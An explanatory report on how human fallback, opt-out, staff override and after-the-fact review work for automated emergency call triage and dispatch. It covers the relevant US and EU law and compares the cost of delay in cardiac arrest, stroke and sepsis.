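# Human fallback and opt-out rights in time-critical automated decisions: how they work and what they cost

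## The ways a person can stand behind an automated emergency decision

Automated decision systems are programs that sort, score or decide cases that people used to handle alone, such as loan applications, benefit claims and ambulance calls. Many laws and policies give the people affected some claim to human involvement. An opt-out lets them refuse the automated route and deal with a person. A fallback requires people to take over when the system breaks down or meets a case it cannot handle. Other rules require someone to review the result, before or after it takes effect. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document from 2022, put all three under one principle, and public debate often calls them all "a human in the loop". Confusing them does little harm in a loan office, but in an ambulance control room the differences determine who waits and for how long.

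A decision is time-critical when its value falls noticeably within seconds, minutes or hours of waiting. In cardiac arrest, the heart has stopped pumping and the chance of survival drops with every minute without chest compressions, so even twenty seconds on hold does harm. Dispatchers already fail to recognise up to 25% of arrests outside hospital during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, and those patients lose the chance of help from a bystander coached by phone. In stroke, treatments that reopen a blocked vessel in the brain work better the sooner they start, so a twenty-minute delay does far more harm than a two-minute one. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, usually worsens over hours. Waiting ten minutes for a nurse to ring back would probably do little harm to a sepsis patient but would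 probably be fatal in cardiac arrest. The harm from waiting for a human check therefore depends on the patient's condition, which nobody knows yet when the call comes in.

### From the ring to the hospital door

Software handles part of an emergency call before anyone speaks. *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework* describes how a caller's mobile phone in Copenhagen transmits its position automatically. The dispatcher still asks for the address. A program also holds the call in a queue until an operator is free. Alex Dizengof of Carbyne, a company that makes software for emergency call centres, calls that queue "blind" because a caller with a heart attack goes to the back of it like everyone else.

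In most places a person answers emergency calls, but Seoul has begun to let software answer when its 720 emergency lines fill up. A voice program there can take up to 240 waiting calls at once and pass the urgent ones to staff first. In its first four months it took 11,434 calls and classed 2,250 as urgent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI to Handle 119 Emergency Calls Without Waiting*. The article doesn't report how many urgent calls the program missed, so these figures don't show whether the sorting is safe.

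A person then asks the caller questions that a program has scripted. English ambulance services use one of two scripted systems, the Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System (AMPDS) or NHS Pathways. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* describes how AMPDS begins. The call handler asks what happened, then whether the patient is conscious, then whether the patient is breathing. If the answer to both of the last two questions is "no", the call gets a cardiac arrest code and the highest level of response. This order lets the most urgent cases leave the script early while the others go through longer questioning. NHS England (2017) recommended that every ambulance service in the country ask three such questions before full triage. According to Benger in *What's next for England's ambulance services*, the extra questioning time for other callers and a new set of codes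 together freed 15,000 to 16,000 ambulances and other resources a week, mainly by ending duplicate responses, and help reached the sickest patients faster.

Newer software follows emergency calls as they happen. In Snohomish County, Washington, a program called Cora checks off the questions the dispatcher has covered and never speaks to the caller, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. Operators in Norfolk, Virginia, see a live transcript.

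The answers then produce a classification. In AMPDS this is a code made up of a number, a letter and another number. *Nine golden codes* gives the example 09-E-01, in which 09 is cardiac or respiratory arrest, E is the most severe level, and 01 means that the patient is not breathing at all. Staff can change the code by hand if they learn more. The classification determines the priority, but countries divide the work between staff and software differently. In Copenhagen the medical dispatcher, who is a nurse or a paramedic, picks one of 38 main categories and an urgency from A to E, and the software then proposes a default response, according to *Why and when citizens call for emergency help*. In English services the priority depends more on the code.

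Choosing the vehicle is a separate job. *Cross-sectional study of the prehospital management of adult patients* describes how Yorkshire's ambulance service coordinates it through a computer-aided dispatch system, with options ranging from telephone advice to specialist crews. In Copenhagen, technical dispatchers choose the vehicle to fit the urgency that the medical dispatcher has set, according to *Medical dispatchers' perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls*. The ambulance crew then alerts the hospital. Dutch crews do this twice, by phone through the dispatch nurse and by digital message, according to *A tailored e-learning program to improve handover*. At the hospital, a triage nurse ranks the patient against everyone else in the waiting room, and in some hospitals software proposes the rank.

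Researchers have tried artificial intelligence at nearly every one of these points, but they have done less testing in live control rooms. Miles, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, sorted 236 publications by stage, from planning the whole system to predicting patient outcomes. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, call for prospective, real-world evaluation before such tools become routine, but several cities have started using them without it.

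### Two ways of being wrong

Any of these steps can result in under-triage, which means rating a case as less urgent than it is, or over-triage, which means rating it as more urgent. As an example with invented counts, suppose a program listens to 1,050 calls and flags the ones it scores as life-threatening.

| | Program flags the call | Program does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening | 40 | 10 | 50 |
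| Not life-threatening | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Total | 100 | 950 | 1,050 |

The 10 missed calls are under-triage and the 60 false alarms are over-triage. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the program flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, 940 of 1,000, or 94%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, 40 of 100, or 40%, and it depends heavily on how rare the emergency is. If only 5 callers were in danger, the same program would flag 4 of them along with the same 60 false alarms, and about 6% of its flags would be correct. Over-triage rates also need careful reading because some authors divide the false alarms by all non-urgent cases (6% here) and others by all flags (60%).

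A clinician who reviews every flag will check 100 calls and can strike out the 60 false alarms, but she will not see the 10 calls the program missed. To find those, she would have to review the other 950 calls, or 95 for each one found.

### Five arrangements

Five different arrangements put a person behind the machine. They differ in who starts them, at what moment, and who pays for the time.

| Arrangement | Who triggers it | When | Delay for the person affected | Delay for others |
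|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A standing rule, for every case of a given kind | Before anything happens | Always, for as long as the check lasts | Yes, if the checker has other calls waiting |
| Override by staff | A dispatcher, nurse or clinician who disagrees | During the call or soon after | Slight, unless the new choice is slower | Slight, though it may redirect an ambulance |
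| Opt-out | The caller or patient | On meeting the automated route | The wait for a free person | Yes, for anyone behind them in the human queue |
| Fallback | A breakdown, or a case outside the system's limits | When the system stops or gives up | The wait for a free person | Severe if the whole system is down |
| Review after the event | An auditor, a manager or a complaint | Hours to months later | None | None directly, but it takes staff time |

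Most people picture a person approving the decision before anyone acts on it, and English ambulance services show how much the resulting delay depends on design. Their Category 2 covers suspected heart attacks and strokes but also burns and severe headaches. Under a national scheme, clinicians ring some of these callers back to check whether they need an ambulance. They are selected by the codes the triage software assigns, and South East Coast Ambulance Service (2025) trains its staff to pass on only certain combinations of symptoms, with exceptions when demand is high. In the West Midlands, the service held back some ambulances for up to 23 minutes while the clinician checked. London, the South Western service and the East Midlands sent an ambulance as soon as one was free and made the call at the same time, according to HSJ's *National rollout for triage scheme which cut ambulance journeys*.

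Only the West Midlands version requires approval before action. The parallel version is a provisional action, which starts at once and stops if a person finds it unnecessary. The patient loses no time, but this saves an ambulance journey only if the clinician finishes first. The Independent reported that in trials in London and the West Midlands, clinicians who rang people back steered nearly half of them towards other care. NHS England told HSJ that the pilot had cut journeys by 4% with no adverse incidents.

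An override requires a person to disagree with the system. Since December 2023, software from the Danish company Corti has listened to Seattle's 911 medical calls and sent dispatchers a pop-up when it rates a call as suitable for a nurse line in Texas. The dispatcher must approve any transfer. A dispatcher who ignores the pop-up overrides the recommendation, and *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the fire department says it does not penalise anyone for this. The prompts may still have changed what dispatchers do, since transfers to the nurse line rose by 32% (Corti had announced 50%). That figure does not show how many of the extra transfers were right.

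Seattle's callers have no opt-out. Nobody told them that software was listening, and the law professor Ryan Calo told Beekman that a person in a medical emergency has no other number to call. According to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026), an AI system has answered Norfolk's non-emergency police line since September 2026, and callers can opt out by saying "I want to speak to an agent".

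Opt-out, where a caller refuses the automated system, is easy to confuse with fallback, where the system fails the caller, because both usually put the caller in a queue for a human operator. An agency that logs both as "transfers" cannot later work out how many callers wanted a person from the start.

Review after the event delays nobody, but it cannot help the patient whose case is reviewed. It also needs records, and in 2022 Seattle's fire department exempted ambulances ordered by the nurse line from its time standards and tracking. When the city council took up the matter in 2026, a councilmember pointed out that the city could not tell whether one patient's wait of more than ten hours was unusual, according to Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. Seattle also uses software to review dispatchers' work. Corti's software checks finished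 calls to see whether the dispatchers asked the right questions.

### New Orleans and San Diego

The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs 911 in New Orleans, has used an AI agent since the autumn of 2023 only to handle repeat calls about the same car crash, which can number twenty or more. According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the agent answers only if someone has already reported the crash and responders know of it, every operator is on another call, and the new call comes from within 200 metres of the crash.

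Press accounts disagree about whether the AI agent answers only when all the operators are busy. Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, a reprint from the Times-Picayune, reports that every caller inside the radius goes straight to the agent. Karl Fasold, OPCD's director, said in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* that the operators must be busy first, and both WWL's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* and Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) report the same condition. OPCD had a motive to stress the limits because it was rebutting a story that AI had replaced its staff, but it also runs the system, so the narrower version is probably right. In that case, a caller's alternative to the agent is waiting on hold.

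The agent tells the caller that this is New Orleans 911 and asks whether the call is about the accident at a named location. Any reply but "yes", in any language, puts the caller back in the queue for a person. After a "yes", the agent explains that responders know about the crash, that anyone involved in it or with more to report should stay on the line, and that everyone else may hang up. The agency does not announce that the voice is a machine, but callers don't need to know this to reach a person.

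The weakness is that a caller can answer "yes" by mistake. A driver in a second collision fifty metres further on, for example, might think the question is about her own. Fasold told WWL that these calls no longer count as abandoned, so no operator calls her back if she hangs up. The recording is kept, and the agency says its compliance team audits the tool heavily, but an audit would come too late to help her.

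The tool's best-known error came during the truck attack on Bourbon Street on New Year's Day 2025. Fasold told the Times-Picayune that the agent took the first two 911 calls before passing them to a person, and that for roughly 20 seconds the system recorded the attack as a hit-and-run. That account is hard to reconcile with the agency's rule that the agent should answer the first callers about a new event only if an earlier crash nearby is already on the log. The newspaper did not explain the discrepancy.

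At the San Diego County Sheriff's Office, people answer every 911 call, while a voice agent from the company Hyper has answered the non-emergency line since 6 March 2026. The agent offers Spanish, asks why the person is calling, and then gives an answer, texts a link or transfers the call, according to Police1, a trade site for police. East County Magazine's *San Diego County Sheriff's Department using new AI tool* (2026) lists five situations in which the agent hands the call to a dispatcher: an active emergency, a request it cannot understand, a language it does not support, unusual activity or discrepancies during the call, and anything outside its standard procedures. Live dispatchers also handle every call that needs a deputy.

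Callers transferred to a person may still have to wait. When Hyper cannot work out what to do, or when a caller asks for a person, the caller joins a queue for the same dispatchers who answer 911, according to Figueroa (2026), in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*. The average hold in that queue was a little over two minutes on one day in March. Captain Nathan Rowley, the dispatch centre's commander, explained in Government Technology's *San Diego County Sheriff Uses AI on Non-Emergency Calls* that the software can move a caller up the queue once it knows the reason for the call. Someone who asks for a human before giving a reason probably loses that chance.

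Rowley told Police1 that the arrangement had also confused some dispatchers, who worried that they needed the AI system's permission to send a deputy, and that the office could have explained Hyper better to its staff.

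## What laws require, and what they allow when delay is dangerous

Seattle, Norfolk and San Diego County each decided when their callers can reach a person. In some places, laws and official policies limit that choice. Their drafters mostly had slower decisions in mind, such as loans, benefits and job applications, and wrote little about patients who cannot wait. Most binding rules either give staff the power to intervene or provide for human review after the decision has taken effect.

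### The Blueprint and the federal memos

The non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is still the fullest description of what a right to a human alternative might contain, although the US government now keeps it only as an archived page. In it, the White House wrote that people should be able to opt out of automated systems "where appropriate", which depends on what they can reasonably expect in that setting, and that nobody should be worse off for doing so. It also called for human fallback when a system fails, makes an error or produces a result that someone wants to contest. In time-critical systems, that fallback should be available immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs.

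The examples are mild. In one, a building manager opens the door when the card reader fails, and the list of time-critical systems includes voting, building access and payroll as well as critical parts of health care. An emergency control room has a much harder job than the building manager, because many people need help at the same moment and software tends to take over when no human is free. For the same reason, it is hard to keep the promise that people who opt out will not be disadvantaged. Callers who ask for a person on San Diego County's non-emergency line, for example, wait minutes longer.

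The Blueprint also calls for human approval before action. In sensitive fields such as health, automated systems should not intervene directly in high-risk situations, such as medical care, "without human consideration". Applied literally to an ambulance service, this would stop software from sending a crew to an apparent cardiac arrest until someone agreed, even if nobody was free. This is compatible with the promise of no waiting only if a person is always available, and the White House did not explain which demand should give way when nobody is.

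Its reporting standard is more useful. Under it, organisations should publish the number and type of requests for human consideration, the mean wait for each type, the longest wait, and aggregate statistics about who chooses the human alternative. These figures would show whether people who opt out wait longer than people who don't.

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, made part of the Blueprint mandatory. Its memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), required agencies to offer a prominent and convenient opt-out "where practicable", but only for "rights-impacting" AI, meaning roughly AI that shapes decisions about a person's rights or access to services. For AI classed only as "safety-impacting", agencies did not have to offer an opt-out, but they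 had to identify the actions that software could not take without extra human oversight. If immediate human intervention was not practicable, they had to build in a fail-safe that minimised the risk of significant harm.

That last clause is unusual because it covers cases where nobody will be there in time. A sensible fail-safe for a dispatch system might be to send an ambulance whenever the program's result is uncertain.

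The memo also allowed broad exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical operations. The officer could also waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or if offering it would impose undue hardship. The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary where the law allowed. A Department of Veterans Affairs hospital could therefore have argued that a human-only triage line would lead to deaths, but it would have had to make that argument in writing. The memo bound only federal agencies, so it never covered local 911 centres.

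Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply, and a new administration replaced the memo in April 2025. The replacement, M-25-21, dropped the general opt-out, which had been qualified. It kept human oversight, a fail-safe where practicable, and timely human review after a decision, with a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

### The AI Act puts the power in the hands of staff

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is binding law, classes AI as "high-risk" if it is intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch emergency services or set their priority, or to triage emergency patients (Annex III, point 5(d)). High-risk systems remain legal, but the companies that supply them (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers) have extra duties.

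The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultation text, treats a program as high-risk if, for example, it listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency, or flags urgent calls still waiting in a queue. Both are high-risk even though a person makes the decision. Corti's software in Seattle and Seoul's voice program would probably be high-risk too if they ran in Europe. A tool that only transcribes a call and picks out keywords is not high-risk, which would leave out a live transcript like Norfolk's. Older triage scripts are harder to classify, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and a fixed sequence of questions such as AMPDS looks much like that.

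Under the draft, a provider also cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human check, because the class depends on what the system is for. The draft makes a narrow exception for tools that only prepare information, such as a display that shows an incident commander the casualties' locations and body temperatures without ranking them.

Article 14 contains the oversight duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. This is override by staff, one of the five arrangements.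 Article 14 gives patients none of these powers, so it creates no opt-out.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not appear to require someone to check every output before it takes effect. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and staff must be given their oversight powers "as appropriate and proportionate". The strongest evidence is in the article's last paragraph, which requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other features). Even that rule has an exemption for policing and border control where the law considers it disproportionate. Legislators wrote no similar requirement for emergency calls.

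Sending an ambulance provisionally and having a clinician check the call while it is on its way would therefore probably comply. The clinician would need to see what the system had done and be able to undo it.

Software that holds help back is more troubling than software that sends it needlessly. A dispatcher can recall an unneeded ambulance with only a journey wasted, but reversing a low priority after forty minutes does not give the patient that time back. Staff also have no chance to override the program when it fails to flag an emergency, because the call never reaches them for checking. The duty to monitor the system and detect anomalies arguably obliges a service to sample the calls its software did not flag, but a service could reasonably disagree, since Article 14 sets no sampling rate or time limit.

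The stop button requirement leaves a similar gap. If call-answering software is stopped, the "safe state" has to be one in which somebody else answers the calls, which is in effect a fallback. The article does not mention the staff this would take. The Commission must write guidelines on applying these requirements, and they would be the right place to settle both points.

Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The same article requires them to tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about them, a notice that Seattle's callers did not get.

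None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in service by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public ambulance service that installs triage software in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged until August 2030 without meeting any of the duties in Article 14, and a private hospital could do so indefinitely.

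Triage software that assesses patients clinically may also be a medical device, in which case a different route applies. Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws that the Act works alongside. Products in Section A must meet the Act's requirements directly, while products in Section B are, for most purposes, subject only to their own sector's law. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes a Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 to move medical devices from Section A to Section B. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers flag risks in EU AI changes*, the health lawyer Hannah van Kolfschooten and two co-authors warned that the EU's simplification plans could leave medical AI with the high-risk label but without the accompanying duties, including human oversight.

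The Omnibus that became law in July 2026 did not make that move, and its preamble still places the medical device regulations in Section A. It does let the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where a Section A law already provides equivalent protection. If the December proposal passes, a tool that diagnoses patients on arrival could have weaker oversight duties under the AI Act than one that only sorts patients in the waiting room.

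### Whether software may triage alone

The AI Act leaves room for software to act first and for people to correct it afterwards, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, leaves much less. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

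A ranking that determines who gets an ambulance first clearly has significant effects, so the argument is about whether the decision is based "solely" on automated processing. Van Kolfschooten (2024) explains in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* that European data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement, which means that a competent person takes part and has the power to change the decision. A Copenhagen dispatcher who picks the category and urgency herself plainly meets that test, but one who lets through whatever code appears on the screen may not.

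A court ruling has complicated the second case for emergency services. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score sold to banks by the German company SCHUFA could itself be an automated decision. A bank formally granted or refused the loan, but a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Van Kolfschooten argues that the ruling could lead to some medical AI being treated the same way, but accepts that assistive tools need judging case by case. If courts followed that argument, how often staff follow a triage program would affect a service's legal position. A program they follow 99 times out of 100 would look more like the decision-maker than one they follow 70 times.

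A service that lets software rank callers with no human involved would need to qualify for one of the three exceptions in Article 22.

A decision may be automated if it is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation. Someone who dials 112, the European emergency number, is not entering into a contract in any ordinary sense. Even at a private clinic the exception would not apply, because triage uses health data, and Article 22 requires either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law for automated decisions based on health data.

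Explicit consent has to be informed, specific and freely given, and ticking a box is not enough. A patient in cardiac arrest cannot give it, and a bystander who makes the call is not the person whose consent matters. A conscious caller could say yes, but she would hardly be choosing freely if she had no other number to call. Van Kolfschooten doubts that patients can consent freely even in ordinary care, because health professionals have more power than they do and the tools are hard to understand.

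The remaining option is a law that authorises the automated decision and lays down suitable safeguards. The GDPR allows organisations to process health data to protect the life of someone who cannot consent, but Article 22 does not extend that permission to fully automated decisions. A parliament would have to pass a statute to make saving lives an exception.

Such a statute might be free to choose its own safeguards, because the wording of Article 22 ties the minimum ones (human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a chance to contest the decision) to the contract and consent exceptions. A law on emergency triage could, for example, provide for sending an ambulance provisionally while a clinician listens to the call. It would still have to be proportionate, and a court might expect a human check somewhere. This is consistent with the abstract of *Regulating AI-Driven Triage*,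 a 2026 study of the EU rules, which concludes that Article 22 makes fully automated triage hard to justify. The abstract also puts the triage accuracy of large language models at roughly 70 to 90%, so it describes a technical obstacle as well as a legal one.

There is a serious case against a rule this strict. When every line is busy, the alternative to automated sorting may be the "blind" queue. That queue is also automatic, but it probably escapes Article 22 because it evaluates nobody. The law can therefore restrict a program that sorts imperfectly more than one that doesn't sort at all. However, a faulty program may push the same kinds of patients to the back every time, while a queue delays people in the order they called. Which danger is greater depends on how often the program misses real emergencies and how long the queue is, and Article 22 takes neither into account.

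Its remedies are also badly suited to emergencies. *‘Leading by Science’ through Covid-19*, an article about the data store that England's health service built during the pandemic, discusses a patient who is diverted to or from a particular hospital because of the system's predictions. The patient could legally ask for meaningful information about the logic of the decision and challenge it, but the article calls it "appallingly inappropriate" to expect this of someone who may be close to dying.

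Recent and proposed changes do not alter the position much. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of the circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, but the list kept the same three grounds and added none for emergencies. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, went further in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make many kinds of solely automated decisions if they tell the people affected and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But the old restrictions remain for decisions that rely on health data, so automated triage still needs explicit consent or a legal basis in the public interest.

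### Colorado and California

American states have mostly regulated automated decisions as a matter of consumer protection. Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, expressly addressed danger to life. It let people appeal an adverse decision from a high-risk system, with human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal was not in their best interest. The act's example was delay that might put the person's life or safety at risk.

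This exception seems to assume that an appeal delays the decision, but an appeal wouldn't hold up an ambulance already on its way. If software had refused to send one, a quick appeal might have been the only thing that could help, and a careless reading of the exception could have led a service to deny it. A later bill to amend the act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, would have ruled out appeals against "time-limited" decisions. In that bill the term meant decisions about goods, services or opportunities with an expiry date fixed in advance, so it had nothing to do with medical urgency.

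Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's 2024 scheme for decisions made from 1 January 2027. An organisation that uses software to materially influence an important decision, such as one about access to health care or essential government services, must tell people so. If the outcome is adverse, it has thirty days to explain the software's role and the person's rights. If the person asks, it must then offer "meaningful human review and reconsideration" to the extent commercially reasonable. This review happens after the decision, and the law sets no deadline for it and makes no exception for urgent cases. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, normally after giving the organisation sixty days to fix the problem.

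The law lists health care as a covered field but exempts most of it. The human review duty does not apply to "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except in employment decisions. Covered entities include nearly all hospitals and most ambulance companies that bill insurers. They need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. Medical devices under the Food and Drug Administration's oversight are also exempt. A Colorado hospital that uses software to decide who qualifies for discounted care must tell patients how to request human review, where it applies, but a hospital that uses software to rank its emergency patients has no such duty. Health-care providers qualify for the exemption only if they operate from a location in Colorado. A nurse line in another state, like the Texas line that takes Seattle's calls, might therefore have to offer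 its Colorado callers a human review that a local hospital would not.

It is doubtful that the act covers 911 dispatch. Its list includes essential government services, and dispatch is surely one, but the act applies to a "person doing business in Colorado", a phrase that fits a county emergency centre poorly. It also excludes routine "administrative routing", unless the routing materially influences access to a service. A slow ambulance would also have to count as an adverse outcome, which the act defines mainly in terms of refusals, reductions and worse terms. The attorney general can clarify some of this through rules. Until then, a caller in Denver probably should not rely on the act.

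The Colorado General Assembly defined meaningful human review in unusually demanding terms. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must also consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, understand the main factors behind the software's output, and not default to that output. For an emergency call, the primary evidence is what the caller said. A clinician who rings back or listens to the recording would satisfy the definition, but a supervisor who glances at the code on the screen would not. Such a review takes minutes, so requiring it before sending an ambulance to a cardiac arrest would be dangerous. It could instead serve as a check once the ambulance is on the road.

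California has come closest to a general opt-out in binding law. Its privacy regulator finalised rules in 2025 that let consumers opt out when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions, including decisions about health-care services. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. A person counts as involved in the decision only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal a decision afterwards to a human reviewer who can overturn it.

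These rules offer little help in emergencies. They apply to larger for-profit businesses, so they don't cover public 911 centres, and separate medical privacy laws govern much of the information that hospitals and doctors hold. They might cover a commercial symptom-checking app, but a business that has already started processing someone's data has up to fifteen business days to act on an opt-out.

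### Which rights work during an emergency

A patient can use these rights during an emergency only if they know software is involved, are well enough to object, and have a person ready to take over. Few of these rules ensure that any of these conditions is met.

| Rule | Force | Main arrangement | What a caller can use during the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Blueprint | None | Opt-out and immediate fallback | Nothing enforceable |
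| M-24-10 | Federal agencies, until April 2025 | Opt-out, with waivers | Nothing now |
| M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Oversight by staff, review after the event | Nothing directly |
| AI Act, Article 14 | From 2 December 2027 for dispatch and triage tools | Override by staff | Nothing directly, but staff can step in |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | A person in the decision, unless an exception applies | A human decision, if the service has planned for one |
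| Colorado SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027 | Review after the event | Nothing |
| California's rules | From 1 January 2027 | Opt-out, or appeal to a person | Perhaps an opt-out from a commercial service |

Article 22 of the GDPR does the most to protect patients in danger, although hardly any would invoke it during an emergency. It works in advance, by requiring a service that wants to automate triage to either keep a person in the decision or find a law that permits full automation. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will work similarly once it applies, because the override must be in the software before a call comes in. Both help patients who cannot speak, since neither depends on the patient asking for a person.

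People can use the rights to appeal, contest and obtain an explanation only after the decision, and those rights depend on which records survive. Under the AI Act, providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs in their control for at least six months, or longer where other law requires it. In Colorado, an organisation must keep the records it needs to show that it complied for three years from the decision. Six months is short for a medical dispute. If a family learns at an inquest a year after an emergency call that software had ranked the call as low priority, the service might have lawfully deleted the log, unless national rules on medical records required it to keep one.

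## When waiting for a person costs more than it saves

Apart from Article 22 of the GDPR, these laws mostly let emergency services decide whether a person should check a program's output before anyone acts on it. The answer depends on how many mistakes the check would correct and how much harm the delay would cause. Researchers have usually estimated that harm by comparing patients who got help sooner with patients who got it later, but those comparisons are harder to interpret than they look.

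### What a minute costs

Delay is most dangerous in cardiac arrest. In 2024, 10.5% of American adults whom ambulance crews treated for an arrest outside hospital left hospital alive, according to *Part 1* of the American Heart Association's resuscitation guidelines (del Rios, 2025). The figure was 13.0% when a bystander saw the collapse and began cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR).

*Association Between Delays in Time to Bystander CPR and Survival* (2024) compares the odds of survival, meaning the number who lived divided by the number who died, among 78,048 Americans who collapsed in front of a witness and got CPR from a member of the public. The odds were 9% lower when CPR began after two to three minutes than when it began within one, and 27% lower after four to five minutes. For a patient with a 20% chance of surviving if CPR begins within one minute, 27% lower odds means a chance of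 about 15%, a loss of roughly one percentage point per minute of delay.

Survival falls at a similar rate as the ambulance takes longer to arrive. *Clinical outcomes following out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2023), which covers 41,012 witnessed arrests, found that each extra minute of response time was associated with 8% lower odds of survival. At the American average survival rate of 10.5%, that is a loss of about 0.8 percentage points a minute. Bystander CPR raised the odds by 70% but did not reduce the effect of each minute's delay, so the ambulance is just as urgent after a dispatcher has coached a caller through chest compressions. A Dutch study that Mundell (2024) reports in *Every Minute Counts* found 6% lower odds of survival for each minute before the first defibrillator shock.

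All of these are well below the usual figure, repeated in *Recruiting and Training Junior Medical Students as Basic Life Support Instructors*, of a 10% reduction in the probability of survival for every minute without CPR. That could mean a tenth of the patient's remaining chance, so that 20% becomes 18%, or ten percentage points, so that 20% becomes 10% and then zero. The second reading can hold only for patients who start with excellent chances, and even for them it looks too steep. A well-known model from King County, Washington, covers 1,667 such patients, whose hearts were in a rhythm that a shock can treat. Their estimated survival was 67% with instant treatment and fell by 5.5 percentage points for each minute without treatment.

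*Do differences in emergency medical services (EMS) response time to an arrest* reports that 27.3% of patients who collapsed in front of an ambulance crew were alive after thirty days, compared with 17.5% of those who collapsed in front of a bystander and got CPR, and 5.0% of those who collapsed in front of a bystander and got none. The gap between the first and last groups, about 22 percentage points, is a rough measure of how far survival can fall when help is delayed. If survival fell by ten points a minute, it would drop by that much in just over two minutes. Adjusting for differences between the patients widened the gap, so the true maximum loss is probably somewhat higher.

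Korean data fit the gentler slope. Cho and Sohn (2026), in *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, found that bystander CPR brought an absolute gain of 12.2 points when someone called for help within a minute of the collapse, 9.2 points when the call came after two to five minutes, and 3.8 points when it came after more than five. The exact values deserve little trust because the registry had no record, for 70% of otherwise eligible cases, of whether a bystander had tried CPR.

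Stroke is slower, and the evidence on it is better. *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke* describes a pooled analysis of nine randomised trials of alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug, with 6,756 patients. Treatment within three hours of the first symptoms raised the odds of a good outcome by about 75%, and treatment between three and four and a half hours raised them by about 26%. The extra risk of fatal bleeding was about the same whenever patients got the drug, so later treatment carries a similar risk for less benefit.

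*Silver Jubilee of Stroke Thrombolysis With Alteplase* estimates that each minute saved adds an average of 1.8 days of healthy life, and *Construction and application of a time-saving mode in China* gives 4.2 days when a large vessel is blocked. At those rates, a treatable patient loses between half a day and a day and a half to a twenty-second check, and would have lost between 41 and 97 days to the longest hold in the West Midlands, which was 23 minutes. These estimates are open to some doubt, because *If Time Is Brain Where Is the Improvement in Prehospital Time* (2017) notes that trial data had not consistently shown better outcomes with earlier treatment.

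A delay of a few minutes seems to matter very little in sepsis. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* (2026) follows 15,317 emergency patients. Of those who got antibiotics within an hour, 35.9% died, compared with 47.4% of those who got them later. After adjustment for severity and other differences, the death rate in the early group was about 6% lower, and the risk rose more noticeably only after about three hours. *When might we consider using the newer β-lactam agents as empirical therapy* (2026) calls the link between timing and mortality controversial.

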